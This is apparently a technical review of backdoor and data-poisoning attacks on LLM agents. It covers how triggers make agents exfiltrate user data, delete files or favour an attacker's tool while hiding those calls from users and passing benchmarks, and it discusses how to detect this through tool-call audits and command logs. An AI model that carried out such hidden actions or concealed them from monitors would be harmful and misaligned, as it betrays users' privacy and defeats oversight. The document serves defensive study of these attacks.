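At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector catches 5% of the attacks, which is no better than flagging one run in twenty at random.

Real attacks satisfy this condition only roughly. Two translation services seldom word a paragraph identically, so someone who compared the texts closely might find a difference. A score that records only whether the task succeeded does not capture that difference.

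When an agent can change its environment, detecting a malicious step also depends on what the test counts as the result. If an agent counts files correctly but also installs a program, a test that inspects the whole machine afterwards could find the program, but a test that checks only the count could not. Like the second test, WebShop's score covers only a narrow result.

The same weakness affects how developers choose training data. A well-made Thought-Attack trajectory earns a full score by design, so a filter like Zeng and colleagues' would keep it and discard benign runs that failed at the end. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the task's outcome also gives the model no incentive to drop the altered steps.

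Datasets of worked reasoning, in which each record holds a question, the written reasoning and an answer, have a similar gap. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes a poisoning attack that edits only the reasoning and keeps the original questions and correct answers, so checking the answers would not reveal it. It targets datasets shared on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where popular collections are downloaded tens of thousands of times a month. Earlier attacks on written reasoning also needed an inserted trigger and wrong answers, either of which a careful user might spot. *Thought-Transfer* concerns models that reason in text. Agents provide further evidence because their tool calls leave a record outside the text the model writes.

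### Three translation tools

Yang and colleagues tested the Thought-Attack on ToolBench, Qin and colleagues' collection of tool-use records. The full set was too large for their computers, so they took about 4,000 trajectories from five categories: movies, mapping, translation, transportation and education. Eighty of these were translation tasks. Three tools in the set can translate text, and the attacker wanted the agent to use one of them, Translate_v3.

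The team selected trajectories that ToolBench already contained and did not write any malicious records. They varied how many of the 80 trajectories used the target tool and divided the rest equally between the other two tools.

| Target tool's share of translation data | Trajectories using the target | Trajectories using each other tool | Share of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% ("clean") | 0 | 40 | 0% |
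| 25% | 20 | 30 | about 0.5% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | about 1.0% |
| 75% | 60 | 10 | about 1.5% |
| 100% | 80 | 0 | about 2.0% |

The first column is the relative poisoning ratio and the last is the absolute ratio. The 100% row covers a supplier who writes all the translation records.

They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on each of the five mixtures and tested each resulting agent on 100 translation requests and 100 other requests. Besides the pass rate, they measured two versions of the attack success rate. ASR-only is the share of translation requests for which the agent called the target tool and no other translator. It fits the case where the agent should not use that tool at all. ASR-once is the share for which the agent called the target tool at least once, which is enough if the attacker wants to read what users translate.

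Yang and colleagues plot their results in a chart and give no percentages in the text. They describe the poisoned agents' pass rates as similar to the clean agent's, and say both success rates show that the poisoned agents were more likely to call the target tool. They conclude that an attacker can control an agent's intermediate steps without changing its final output.

The pass rate only weakly supports the second half of that conclusion. In the team's shopping experiment, pass rates held up while the quality of the purchases fell. An agent could likewise complete every translation request but translate worse. A direct test would compare the translations. The sample is also small. A pass rate of 80% on 100 requests has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so two agents that look similar could differ by several points.

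The comparison with the clean agent has a larger problem. All 80 of that agent's translation examples used the other two tools, so it had never seen the target used. If the examples had been split evenly among the three tools, each would have had about 27, and an agent that copied those proportions would call the target for a third of requests. The agent at 25% had 20 examples of the target and 30 of each rival. If it copied its training data, it would call the target for only a quarter of requests, although it is one of the attacked agents in the experiment. The training data favors the target only in the mixtures with 50% or more.

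The baseline for ASR-once should be even higher. Suppose an unbiased agent tries two of the three tools on each request, perhaps because the first call often fails. Without any poisoning, it would call the target on two-thirds of requests, and its ASR-only would be zero. A fair test would therefore need to report both measures for an agent trained on the even split.

### Backdoor or learned preference

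A backdoor is supposed to stay dormant when its trigger is absent. Here the trigger is any translation request, and the planted behavior is the use of the attacker's translation tool. An agent has no reason to call a translation tool when a user asks about movies, so good conduct on the 100 other requests is a weak test of dormancy. A stricter experiment, which Yang and colleagues did not run, would train an agent to divide ordinary translations evenly among the tools and send only legal contracts, for example, to the attacker's tool.

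Their result is therefore better described as a learned preference. Any fine-tuning on a lopsided set of examples would produce the same thing, and the team suggests that the method could be used to build agents that follow a user's wishes. A company that pays for one translation service would want its agent to behave exactly like the one trained on the 100% mixture. An attacker's training data and the resulting weights could be identical to the company's. The two cases differ in who chose the tool and whether the people relying on the agent know about it.

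There is still a good case for treating the behavior as an attack, because users lose the same privacy whatever it is called. If the attacker runs the translator, every text sent through it reaches the attacker's server, and users who get good translations have no reason to switch services.

The distinction does affect how to interpret a finding, because datasets built in good faith acquire slants too. ChatGPT chose the tool calls in ToolBench, and an agent trained on the full set will tend to inherit its preferences. An agent's strong preference for one tool is therefore not enough to show that there was an attack. The developer's next step is to find out who operates the tool and what it does with the text.

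Reading the training records one at a time can't show whether the data is poisoned either, because each of the 80 translation trajectories is a real run that calls a real service to do the job. As a stopgap, Yang and colleagues advise users to check the quality and toxicity of agent data before training on it. That would help against cruder poison, but it would give a reviewer no reason to reject any of the 80. Only the proportions in which the records use each tool are suspicious, and a supplier of mixed data can make those look normal by adding records that use the other tools for a different subject.

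### The file count

The operating-system attack in *BadAgent* puts the harm in one recognizable step. In Wang and colleagues' example of their training data, a user asks how many files a directory contains. They took an ordinary trajectory for that task, added the trigger to the request and inserted one extra step at the start.

| Part of the record | Original trajectory | Poisoned trajectory |
|---|---|---|
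| Request | Count the files | Count the files, with the trigger phrase added |
| Extra thought | None | Gives the detected trigger as its reason |
| Extra action | None | Downloads and runs a program from an untrusted source |
| Extra observation | None | A message that the server has been attacked |
| Next two steps | List the files, then count them | The same |
| Final answer | 220 | 220 |

This Thought-Attack keeps all the original steps and adds one, whereas the translation attack replaced a step. The added step is much easier to detect in a log. Counting files never requires a program from the internet, so a single run is enough to show that the agent is misbehaving. In the translation attack, a single run shows nothing suspicious, because sending a text to Translate_v3 is a normal way to translate it.

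How much of this the user sees depends on the product. Wang and colleagues describe a model that, at each step, produces an explanation for the user and an action that the surrounding program executes. A user who read the explanations in this example would see the agent mention the trigger, but if the interface displayed only the last line, the user would see only 220.

An attacker can reword the agent's explanation without changing what the machine executes, but the action is harder to disguise. The attack succeeds only if the malicious program reaches the machine and runs, and the software that carries out the agent's commands can record each one regardless of what the model writes about it. Developers who want evidence should therefore keep that software's log of commands and replies rather than rely on a summary written by the agent.

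A backdoored agent may still give a wrong answer in an attacked run even though its training example ended in a correct one. Wang and colleagues counted correct steps on the operating-system task and found that five of the six backdoored agents took a smaller share of them when the trigger was present. The drop ranged from about 5 to 25 percentage points across the five, and for ChatGLM3-6B trained with AdaLoRA the share fell from 61.2% without the trigger to 36.6% with it. The exception was AgentLM-7B trained with QLoRA, whose two shares were nearly equal, at 69.2% and 68.3%.

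This suggests that an agent often does its proper job less well after the attacker's step, and a drop of 20 points might show up as more failed tasks. But the original agents, which had no backdoor, scored 67 to 71% on ordinary requests and 0% on requests with the trigger. That is odd, because a few extra words of small talk should not make a clean agent fail at everything. Perhaps the scoring on triggered runs assumed that the attacker's step had taken place. Neither this measure nor the pass rate in the ToolBench experiment measures how often an attacked agent's final answer matched a clean agent's.

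### Leaking data while doing the job

Two attacks from 2026 give the user real help but add a step that steals information. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) describe Back-Reveal, in which an attacker fine-tunes an open model, presents it as a specialist assistant and gives it away. They built assistants for livestreamers, Alzheimer's caregivers and students of AI.

The trigger is a combination of one to five ordinary words from the specialist's field, which can appear anywhere in the user's request. For example, a question that mentions two common pieces of streaming software might be enough. The agent then reads the user's name, location, contact details and earlier conversations from its session memory and sends what it finds to the attacker's server in a request that resembles a documentation search. It can run a normal search at the same time, and the user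 gets a helpful reply to the original question.

Zhang and Pei trained three models with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters, using 2,500 poisoned samples for each trigger and matching clean samples. They tested each combination of model, field and trigger length on 1,000 triggered requests. The agent read the memory and then contacted the attacker's server in 94.3% to 98.8% of these requests. Longer triggers worked slightly better. The backdoored models scored 0.9% lower than the originals on MT-Bench, a standard test of chat quality.

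They also counted how often the backdoor fired on 5,000 general requests without the trigger. Backdoors with one-word triggers fired on 0.8% to 1.2% of them, and those with longer triggers on at most 0.3%. Because the requests were general, these rates show little about near misses, such as a streaming question that contains only one of two trigger words. Users of a streaming assistant would ask many such questions.

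Zhang and Pei write that the attack leaves "almost no signal in the user-visible response". That follows from the design, because every poisoned sample ends with a useful reply, but their main experiments do not compare triggered replies with a clean model's. MT-Bench does not provide this comparison because it measures ordinary conversations, where the backdoor should be dormant.

One part of the attack does reach the visible conversation. The attacker's server can send back text that mentions, for example, how much streaming quality depends on the user's internet provider, in the hope that the agent will ask which one the user has. Zhang and Pei estimate that five turns of this could collect about 7.8 of 10 personal details from a fully cooperative user, and 0.8 if each turn has only a one-in-four chance of continuing the conversation in a useful direction. These figures are much less certain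 than the single-turn results. Zhang and Pei did not observe them in real conversations, and their formula gives roughly 5 to 6.5 details in the cooperative case, depending on the filters in place, rather than 7.8.

*SilentCall* (2026) tests the silence more directly, with a backdoor that makes an agent issue a malicious tool call when a trigger appears in its context and never mention the call in its reply to the user. As Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) summarize the design in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, the agent behaves properly until the system date reaches a chosen year, then adds a credential-leaking call alongside the legitimate one. A developer who evaluated the model a year early would see nothing wrong unless they changed the date it reads. Haryati and Zychlinski add that standard alignment benchmarks do not reveal the backdoor.

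After ordinary fine-tuning alone, the backdoor fired on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. Further reinforcement learning did not make it more reliable. The researchers did not reward the model for concealment. It learned to leave the call out of its replies from examples that did so, which is consistent with the last term of the Thought-Attack objective. A monitor therefore has to check the agent's actions, because the reply may not show what the agent did.

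The researchers also trained 161 versions with different amounts of poisoned and harmless data. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and whether one did depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But 750 is not a safe threshold, since Yang and colleagues' Query-Attack worked every time with 40 poisoned trajectories, and Wang and colleagues used at most 500 samples. The triggers and tasks differ too much to explain the gap with any confidence, though a model may need more examples to learn a rule about the date than to associate a brand with a kind of shoe.

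The same experiments showed a second threshold. The backdoor fired only on its trigger until the poisoned examples outnumbered the harmless ones, after which it also misfired on ordinary requests. This roughly agrees with Li and colleagues' reproduction of the operating-system attack, in which most of the models misfired when trained on equal numbers of poisoned and clean samples. An attacker who trains the model can easily stay below the limit by adding harmless data.

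Neither attack can be detected from the final answer, but both are easy to spot in the log if someone checks where the calls go. A clean streaming assistant has no reason to send an encoded copy of the user's profile to an unknown server, so the expected number of such calls is zero. The backdoor also sometimes fires without its trigger. At the rates Zhang and Pei report for triggers of two or more words, 5,000 ordinary requests would set it off about 5 to 15 times, so a tester who recorded every outgoing call could find it without knowing the trigger. The attacker's best protection is that the request looks like a documentation search, which a hurried reviewer may let pass.

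### Counting tool calls

Every call to a translation tool is legitimate on its own, so a developer has to audit how the calls are distributed.

Suppose three tools are equally good, and an unbiased agent picks one at random for each of 100 translation requests. The expected number of calls to any one tool is $100/3 \approx 33$, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{100 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3}} \approx 4.7$$

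If an agent called one tool 50 times, that count would be about 3.5 standard deviations above the expected number. The chance of a particular tool reaching 50 or more calls by luck is about 1 in 2,400, and the chance for any of the three is about 1 in 800, so the count would be good evidence of a preference.

Detecting a weaker preference takes more requests. In 100 requests, an unbiased agent would call a particular tool 40 or more times about one time in ten, so 40 calls are only weak evidence of a preference. In 1,000 requests, 400 calls would be about 4.5 standard deviations above the number expected from an unbiased agent.

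This calculation assumes that an agent without a backdoor would call each tool equally often. In practice one translator may support more languages, cost less or come first in the list, and such an agent may have good reason to call it half the time. The expected count is then 50, so a count of 50 is not evidence of a backdoor. The developer therefore needs a baseline from an agent they trust, given the same tools and requests. Yang and colleagues' clean agent would be a poor choice. If it seldom called the tool it had never seen in training, an agent that chose evenly among the tools and called that one 33 times would look compromised by comparison. A second agent trained on the same supplier's data would also be a poor choice, because it would share the bias and make the suspect agent look normal.

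A developer who has no trusted agent for comparison could test the suspect agent by swapping the tools' names and leaving their descriptions in place. An agent that chooses tools by what they do should follow the descriptions, while one that learned to call a particular name should follow the name. The test would miss a preference attached to the description, and it would not distinguish a planted preference from an accidental one.

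The audit is also much better at finding broad preferences than narrow backdoors. An agent might divide its calls evenly except on the 5% of requests that contain a trigger, when it always calls the attacker's tool. That tool would then receive about 37 of 100 calls instead of 33, an excess of less than one standard deviation. It would take around 1,800 requests for the excess to reach three standard deviations, and those requests would have to contain the trigger as often as real ones do. If the developer's test set left out the trigger, the counts would be even.

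## Triggers in screens, task progress and multi-stage workflows

The 2024 attacks used a specific item as the trigger, such as sneakers in a request or a hidden button on a page. Since then, Chinese groups have trained agents to react to a situation, such as a certain kind of task reaching a certain point. Much of this work concerns agents that operate a phone or computer by looking at screenshots and then tapping, scrolling and typing. These agents receive the whole screen as an observation, so a pop-up or an incoming message can trigger an Observation-Attack.

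### A goal combined with a state

*Hidden Ghost Hand* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei, presents AgentGhost, an attack on phone agents. The paper assumes that the attacker trains an agent and publishes it, which is plausible because training one is expensive. OS-Atlas, the open agent used most in the paper, took 17 hours to train on 32 large graphics processors.

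The trigger combines an ordinary phrase in the user's goal with a condition met during the run. The team planted three such triggers in the same model.

| User's goal | State of the run | Extra action in the background |
|---|---|---|
| Download a new app | The agent has already scrolled | Delete a folder |
| Search for something online | A pop-up or loading screen is showing | Open an address the attacker chose |
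| Buy an item | The task has passed a set point | Send details of the phone to the attacker |

All three states are properties of $h_i$, the run's history before step $i$: an earlier action, the latest screen and the length of the run. The backdoor follows the rule

$$\text{attack at step } i \iff q \in G \ \text{ and }\ h_i \in S$$

where $G$ is the set of goals with the right phrase and $S$ is the set of histories with the right state. The agent then continues with the user's task, which makes AgentGhost a Thought-Attack with a two-part trigger.

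Training had two aims. The first was to make the model's internal representations of steps, which are long lists of numbers, similar for steps with the same trigger and different for all others. Steps that had the trigger's goal but not its state counted as clean, so the model had to learn the combination. The second aim was to teach the model, through ordinary fine-tuning, to take the attacker's action on triggered steps and the correct action on all others.

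The separation aim added very little. Without it the ASR was 99.9%, compared with 100% with it, and the share of clean steps that the agent got exactly right was 74.4% instead of 76.4%. The team combines the two aims as

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{separate}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{fine-tune}}$$

and reports setting $\lambda = 1$ in the main experiments. That would give fine-tuning no weight, and a model trained that way would have no reason to produce the attacker's action at all, so either the formula or the setting is probably misprinted.

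The team tested AgentGhost on two collections of recorded phone tasks, AndroidControl and AITZ. The table shows the results for OS-Atlas, a 7-billion-parameter model, with the clean agent's score first in each pair and the backdoored agent's second.

| Test | ASR | Right type of action | Exactly right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl, with instructions for each step | 100% | 97.0% / 96.1% | 75.8% / 76.4% |
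| AndroidControl, with only the overall goal | 99.8% | 86.0% / 82.9% | 61.0% / 59.3% |
| AITZ | 99.7% | 93.9% / 93.4% | 72.5% / 72.3% |

The attack also worked on four other models, and its ASR was lowest, at about 91%, on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. Cheng and colleagues report a 1% loss in ordinary performance, but the loss in the second row is 3 points. On that test, the backdoored agent chose to scroll in only 70.8% of the cases that called for it, compared with 85.6% for the clean agent. A developer might notice this drop by comparing the two agents action by action, but would need a clean version of the same agent.

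All these figures come from predicting one action at a time on recorded screens. Nobody ran the backdoored agent on a live phone to check whether it finished the user's task after the attack. Even the clean agent got about 72% of AITZ steps exactly right, and at that rate it would complete a seven-step task without a mistake about one time in ten.

The team tried five defenses on AITZ, where the attack success rate was 100% without a defense. Filtering odd words out of the request lowered the rate to 87.6%, and translating the request into German and back lowered it to 99.7%. Neither result is surprising, since the trigger words are ordinary and half of the trigger is not in the request. Removing little-used parts of the network and then retraining it lowered the rate to 92.3%, and fine-tuning on clean data lowered it to 80.6%.

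The fifth defense, which the team developed, trained the agent to prefer correct actions over randomly chosen wrong ones. The agent then reproduced the attacker's exact action on only 22.1% of triggered steps, but it still chose the attacker's type of action on 87.5% of them. An agent that tries to delete the wrong folder is still dangerous, so the 22.1% figure overstates how well the defense works.

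### An app icon in a notification

An attacker using AgentGhost has to wait for a user to create the right conditions. *AgentRAE* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker choose when to trigger the backdoor. Four of its seven authors, including both lead authors, work at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and the others are at universities in Sydney and Hong Kong and at Australia's national science agency.

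In one attack on phone agents, the trigger is the icon of an ordinary app, such as TikTok or Discord, in a notification at the top of the screen. The attacker makes the notification appear by sending the victim a message through that app. The agent takes a screenshot every two to three seconds and a notification stays up for two to five, so the agent will usually see it. Each icon triggers one action, and a series of messages from different apps could in principle steer the agent through several steps. One icon makes the agent abandon its task and report to the user that it is complete.

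The pairing is hard to learn because icons are small and notifications look much alike, so the team trained the model in two phases. They first used only screens with triggers and taught the model to represent different icons differently, similar to AgentGhost's separation aim. They then fine-tuned it on clean screens, triggered screens and screens with notifications from harmless apps. The harmless notifications were meant to teach the model to react only to the chosen icons.

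The researchers tested two open phone agents, SeeClick and OdysseyAgent, and trained three versions of OdysseyAgent on different splits of its data. In the table, "plain poisoning" means fine-tuning on the triggered screens without the special design. The last two columns come from a harder test in which the researchers planted an icon for every action the agent could take, seven for SeeClick and nine for OdysseyAgent.

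| Agent | ASR, three icons | ASR, three icons, plain poisoning | ASR, all actions | FPR, all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeClick | 95.6% | 72.1% | 99.6% | 11.0% |
| OdysseyAgent, split by app | 95.9% | 82.4% | 92.2% | 18.6% |
| OdysseyAgent, split by task | 91.9% | 36.6% | 85.1% | 25.4% |
| OdysseyAgent, random split | 90.2% | 76.3% | 89.3% | 12.2% |

Here the FPR is the share of screens with a harmless notification on which the agent still took one of the attacker's actions. The first figure for SeeClick is uncertain because the team gives it as 92.5% elsewhere. Clean performance fell by less than 4 points in the tests with three icons and by up to 6 points in the tests with all actions.

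The separation phase mattered more here than in AgentGhost. Skipping it lowered the ASR on OdysseyAgent from 92.0% to 81.3% on average. On the random split, partly separated icons gave an ASR of 74% to 78%, lower than the 82% without the phase. The triggers probably explain the difference between the two attacks, since a phrase in the goal is easier for a model to pick up than an icon that takes up very little of the screen.

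Luo and colleagues report false activation rates between one in nine and one in four, although they describe false activations as rare. A phone receives dozens of notifications a day. At the lowest rate, 11%, a tester who showed the agent 20 harmless notifications would see at least one false activation about 90% of the time. The tester could recognize it without guessing the icon, by giving the agent the same screen with and without the notification and comparing the two actions. This test might work less well against a backdoor with only three icons, for which Luo and colleagues report no false positive rate.

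As with AgentGhost, the tests used recorded screens, and the clean agents completed at most 12% of whole tasks. None of the experiments sent an agent a series of real messages. If each action succeeded 92% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of three would succeed about 78% of the time.

Conventional repairs reduced the ASR only slightly. On the random split, clean fine-tuning lowered it from 90.2% to 86.4%, and two more elaborate methods had even less effect. Hiding notifications from the agent would remove the trigger, but the agent would then miss messages it needs, such as login codes.

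### A correct plan and a wrong click

Some phone and computer agents use one model to decide what to do and write it as an instruction, such as pressing the "submit" button, and a second model to find the button on the screen. In *VisualTrap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked the second model by poisoning 10% of the examples that teach it to match descriptions to positions on a screen. Each poisoned example had a 20-pixel-wide patch of visual noise somewhere on the screen and gave the patch's position as the correct answer.

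The resulting models were about as accurate as clean ones on ordinary screens. When the patch was present, they pointed to it in about 94% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for clean models. The training data came from phones and websites, but the attack worked at least as well on desktop screens, succeeding about 97% of the time. An attacker could hide the patch in a profile picture or a product photo on a site the agent visits.

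If the backdoor in a two-model agent is in the model that reads the screen, the planning model's thoughts are still correct, so reading them won't reveal the attack. To expose it, the log has to include the coordinates of each click and what was at that position. Ye and colleagues poisoned single screens rather than whole trajectories, but a developer who builds on someone else's screen-reading model inherits the same risk.

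### Planning, memory and tools

Larger agents also keep memory between runs and use tools written by other people, which gives an attacker more places to insert a trigger. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test bed for comparing attacks at the planning, memory and tool-use stages of an agent's work. A wrapper around each stage can insert a trigger and record everything that follows. The team ran seven published attacks: two on planning, three on memory and two on tools.

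The attacker had a different aim in each of the four tasks. In question answering, the attacker wanted the agent to give a wrong answer in fluent prose. In programming, the aim was a destructive operation, such as deleting a database, alongside plausible code. In web browsing, it was a wrong purchase, and in simulated driving, an unsafe maneuver such as a sudden stop. The table gives the results by model family.

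| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.6% | 78.0% | 60.3% |
| Claude | 10.4% | 54.8% | 23.1% |
| Gemini | 39.5% | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen | 35.4% | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek | 27.8% | 38.9% | 42.2% |

The GPT figures in Feng and colleagues' abstract are average ASRs, although the abstract calls them rates of "trigger persistence", which suggests a measure of how long a trigger kept its influence during a run. The 43.6% for planning, for instance, is the average for one attack on two models and three tasks, excluding web browsing. The averages also hide large differences. On the GPT models, one of the two tool attacks succeeded in about 88% of cases and the other in about 33%.

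The question-answering results have a more serious problem. The attacker's aim is a wrong answer, and the team says it measured accuracy on the same triggered runs, so the ASR and the accuracy should add up to no more than 100%. For one Qwen model and one memory attack, they were 86.0% and 84.8%. Either the two figures come from different runs, or an attack could count as successful without changing the answer. Until that is clear, the evidence that agents stay accurate under attack is weak, at least for this task.

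In their original forms, only one of the seven attacks, BadAgent (Wang and colleagues, 2024), involves training the agent's model, which makes it the most relevant to a developer worried about training data. The team ran it only on models whose weights are public, but ran the other six on closed commercial models as well. Outsiders cannot retrain those closed models in this way, so the six attacks cannot depend on doing so. Like prompt injection, they work through what the agent reads, although some may involve training another component, such as the one that searches the agent's memory. A developer can end them by cleaning the memory or replacing the affected tool.

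BadAgent had an attack success rate (ASR) of 7% to 27% in the test bed, far below the 85% to 100% in the original experiments. Feng and colleagues describe it, like the rest, as a disturbance inserted into the planning stage and mention no fine-tuning, which may explain the gap. The test bed therefore provides little evidence about backdoors from poisoned trajectories. It provides more about memory poisoning, where the ASR on GPT models rose from 53% to 98% as the poisoned share of the stored material rose from 10% to 50%. One of the tool attacks, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues' *DemonAgent* (2025), also does not alter the agent's training data.

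### How many conditions a tester has to try

A tester can look for a trigger word by trying a list of words, but when the trigger is a state, the tester also has to create that state. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* gives an example in which the trigger is a directory that contains a particular file, so no wording of the request would reveal it.

Suppose 2% of a developer's test runs have the kind of goal the attacker chose. If the goal alone triggers the backdoor, the developer needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one triggered run. If the run must also reach a state that occurs in one run out of ten, independently of the goal, only 0.2% of runs trigger the backdoor, and the developer needs about 1,500. Each extra condition multiplies the number of runs needed again.

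Testing chosen combinations of conditions takes fewer runs than testing at random. A phone agent chooses its next action from the goal, the history and the current screen, so a tester can edit recorded runs and see how the action changes. With 50 kinds of goal, 10 kinds of earlier action, 10 kinds of screen and 10 stages of progress, there are 50,000 combinations. But each AgentGhost trigger combines one goal with one state, so it is enough to cover every pair of conditions, which could take as few as 500 tests. The method only works if the attacker's condition is on the tester's list and the tester records background actions as well as taps.

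Testing triggers in pairs does not reveal a backdoor that needs a longer chain. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025), another team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, trained shopping agents to buy the most expensive item in WebShop when three triggers appeared in order. The first was a rare string in the request, the second was on the page the agent reached by taking the attacker's first step, and the third was on the page after that. The team also trained the agents to go back if a trigger was missing or out of order. At the final step, four text-based agents took the attacker's action in 95% to 100% of cases when the whole chain was present, and in at most 4% when any part was missing.

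A tester who edits recorded runs would therefore need to include all three triggers. In a working copy of the store, the first trigger is enough, because the agent's own malicious steps lead it to the other two. In tests of this kind, the tester should let the agent act and observe what follows, even though this is slower than asking it for one action at a time.

Good test scores don't rule out a backdoor either. One of the agents, AgentLM, had a success score of 0.38 on ordinary shopping tasks before the experiment, 0.56 after training on clean data alone and 0.68 after training on the mixture with the backdoor. A developer choosing between the two trained versions by these scores would have picked the backdoored one. It also did better than the clean-trained version when the store returned random pages. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gains to the examples of going back, which taught the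 agent to recover from unexpected pages. Two general models that had not been trained for shopping did worse with the backdoor than with clean data alone.

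## How poisoned trajectories get into training data, and whether screening finds them

Developers usually build an agent by starting from someone else's model and adding someone else's records, and they may then run an agent in a live environment to record more. An attacker can plant a backdoor at each of these steps. Li and colleagues list two other openings: adapters, which are small sets of add-on weights that people share and merge into their models, and commercial services that fine-tune a model on data a customer uploads. But the most common assumption in the research they survey is that the attacker can tamper with training data.

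Boisvert and colleagues, who work at the software company ServiceNow and at universities and institutes in Quebec, tested all three steps on the same two benchmarks, providing a check from outside China on the threat that the Chinese groups described. They also ran poisoned data through the screening tools that a careful developer might use.

### A base model with the backdoor already in it

The most direct attack is to train a poisoned model and publish it. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) carried out the training step of this attack with coding agents, which edit files and run commands on the user's computer. They started from about 2,400 successful coding runs by a larger model. In the poisoned runs, a keyword in a tool's output led the agent to make a harmful tool call, such as one that deletes the user's files or gives the attacker remote access. For each poisoned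 run, they added a matching harmless one without the keyword, to teach the model to react only to the keyword. They then fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters.

With about 600 poisoned runs, one for every four clean ones, the attack succeeded in 86% to 100% of tests on tasks like those in training. On five software projects that the models had not seen in training, it succeeded in only 33% to 63%. Doubling the number of poisoned runs raised that range to 84% to 95%, and an attacker who trains the model could easily do this.

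The fine-tuning also made the models worse at coding, so the team added a short stage of reinforcement learning to restore their performance. The smaller model then scored 35.6 on a test of command-line tasks, above the original model's 31.0, while its attack success rate stayed at about 96%. The larger model still scored below its original on both of the team's tests. Later training on clean data may not remove such a backdoor. When Boisvert and colleagues tried it, the attack success rate stayed above 90%.

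A developer who downloads such a model has little to inspect. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoning in a finished model, notes that the attacker may have deleted the poisoned data and that the developer may not have a clean version of the model for comparison. It assumes only that the defender knows which kind of attack to look for.

### Poison in the web text behind a base model

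The publisher of a base model can also be a victim, because pretraining uses text from websites that strangers can write to. In their pretraining attack, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the corpus, about 100 million tokens or half a million short documents. The clean training that followed consisted of fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, further training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

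In the largest model, the backdoor triggered by the ordinary file path got stronger during the clean training. By the team's lenient measure, which requires only one success in 32 attempts, the rate was 30% after pretraining, 92% after the first clean stage and 93% at the end. The first figure is low because a model fresh from pretraining has not yet learned the format of a conversation with an agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that the clean data taught the format without contradicting the rule in the poisoned documents. On a single attempt, the finished agent issued the command 50.9% of the time, with a range of 37% to 62% across three training runs. With the rare string as the trigger, it did so only 1.8% of the time.

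Smaller amounts of poison were much less effective. In a single training run with the rare string, the success rate over 32 attempts was 20% with 0.1% poison, 0.8% with 0.01%, and 1.4% with 0.0005% (about 2,500 documents). The last two success rates are too noisy to rank, but the agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that far fewer documents can plant a simpler backdoor, which makes a model write gibberish after a trigger. In models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents reliably planted the backdoor, although the largest model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Using 100 documents failed. The 250 documents were long and contained about 420,000 tokens, close to the 500,000 in Hu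 and colleagues' weakest attack, which produced a barely measurable backdoor. Gibberish is probably easier to teach than a specific command, and Souly and colleagues tested for it straight after pretraining, with no clean training stages in between.

Neither team had to get its documents past a real developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would reach a training corpus. They did not post anything, and instead replaced existing comments in stored copies of web pages and ran the pages through standard processing tools. The estimate is a product of three probabilities:

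$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment is extracted}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 random pages. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. Trying only pages that have one would reduce the number to about 6,300, which an automated campaign could manage. Matching the half a million documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiment would take more than 12 million such comments. The simulated comments also averaged under 40 words, so each would carry less poison than one of Hu and colleagues' documents.

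The two studies found opposite effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that the attack got stronger with each increase in size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues trained models to favor one company over a rival and found that larger models lost more of this bias in clean fine-tuning. The share that remained fell from about 40% at 65 million parameters to under 15% at 709 million. Ordinary training data may correct a general preference with no trigger more easily than a rule about a rare situation. Neither result shows what would happen in commercial models, which are much larger.

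### Records from a supplier

An attacker who supplies trajectories needs much less poison than one who writes on the web. Boisvert and colleagues tested this on the benchmarks τ-Bench, where an agent uses tools to serve the customers of a simulated shop, and WebArena, where it operates websites modelled on real ones. The poisoned agent leaked information to an outside server and then continued the task, which makes this a Thought-Attack with its trigger in an observation.

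For the shop, a larger model worked through 500 tasks several times, and the team kept 4,000 successful conversations. To poison one, they put an ordinary-looking privacy notice into a customer record that a tool returned, and made the agent's next step a call that sent the customer's details away. For the websites, they used 45,000 recorded steps, each pairing a page with the action to take. They copied some of these steps, added a passage about web accessibility that was invisible to anyone viewing the page, and replaced the action with one that sent the user's goal to the attacker.

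| Benchmark | Poisoned samples | Share of data | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop tools | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Shop tools | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| Shop tools | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| Websites | 225 | 0.5% | Lowest number with any success |
| Websites | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

A shop sample is a whole conversation and a website sample is a single step, so their counts are not directly comparable. In the shop test, twenty extra conversations took the backdoor from almost never working to working almost every time, and the threshold could easily be a little higher or lower in another training run.

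Adding clean data may not weaken such poison. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different mixtures and found that the number of poisoned samples mattered far more than their share of the data. But the number needed varies between attacks, and Syros and colleagues' 600 runs were not enough for the attack to work on unfamiliar projects.

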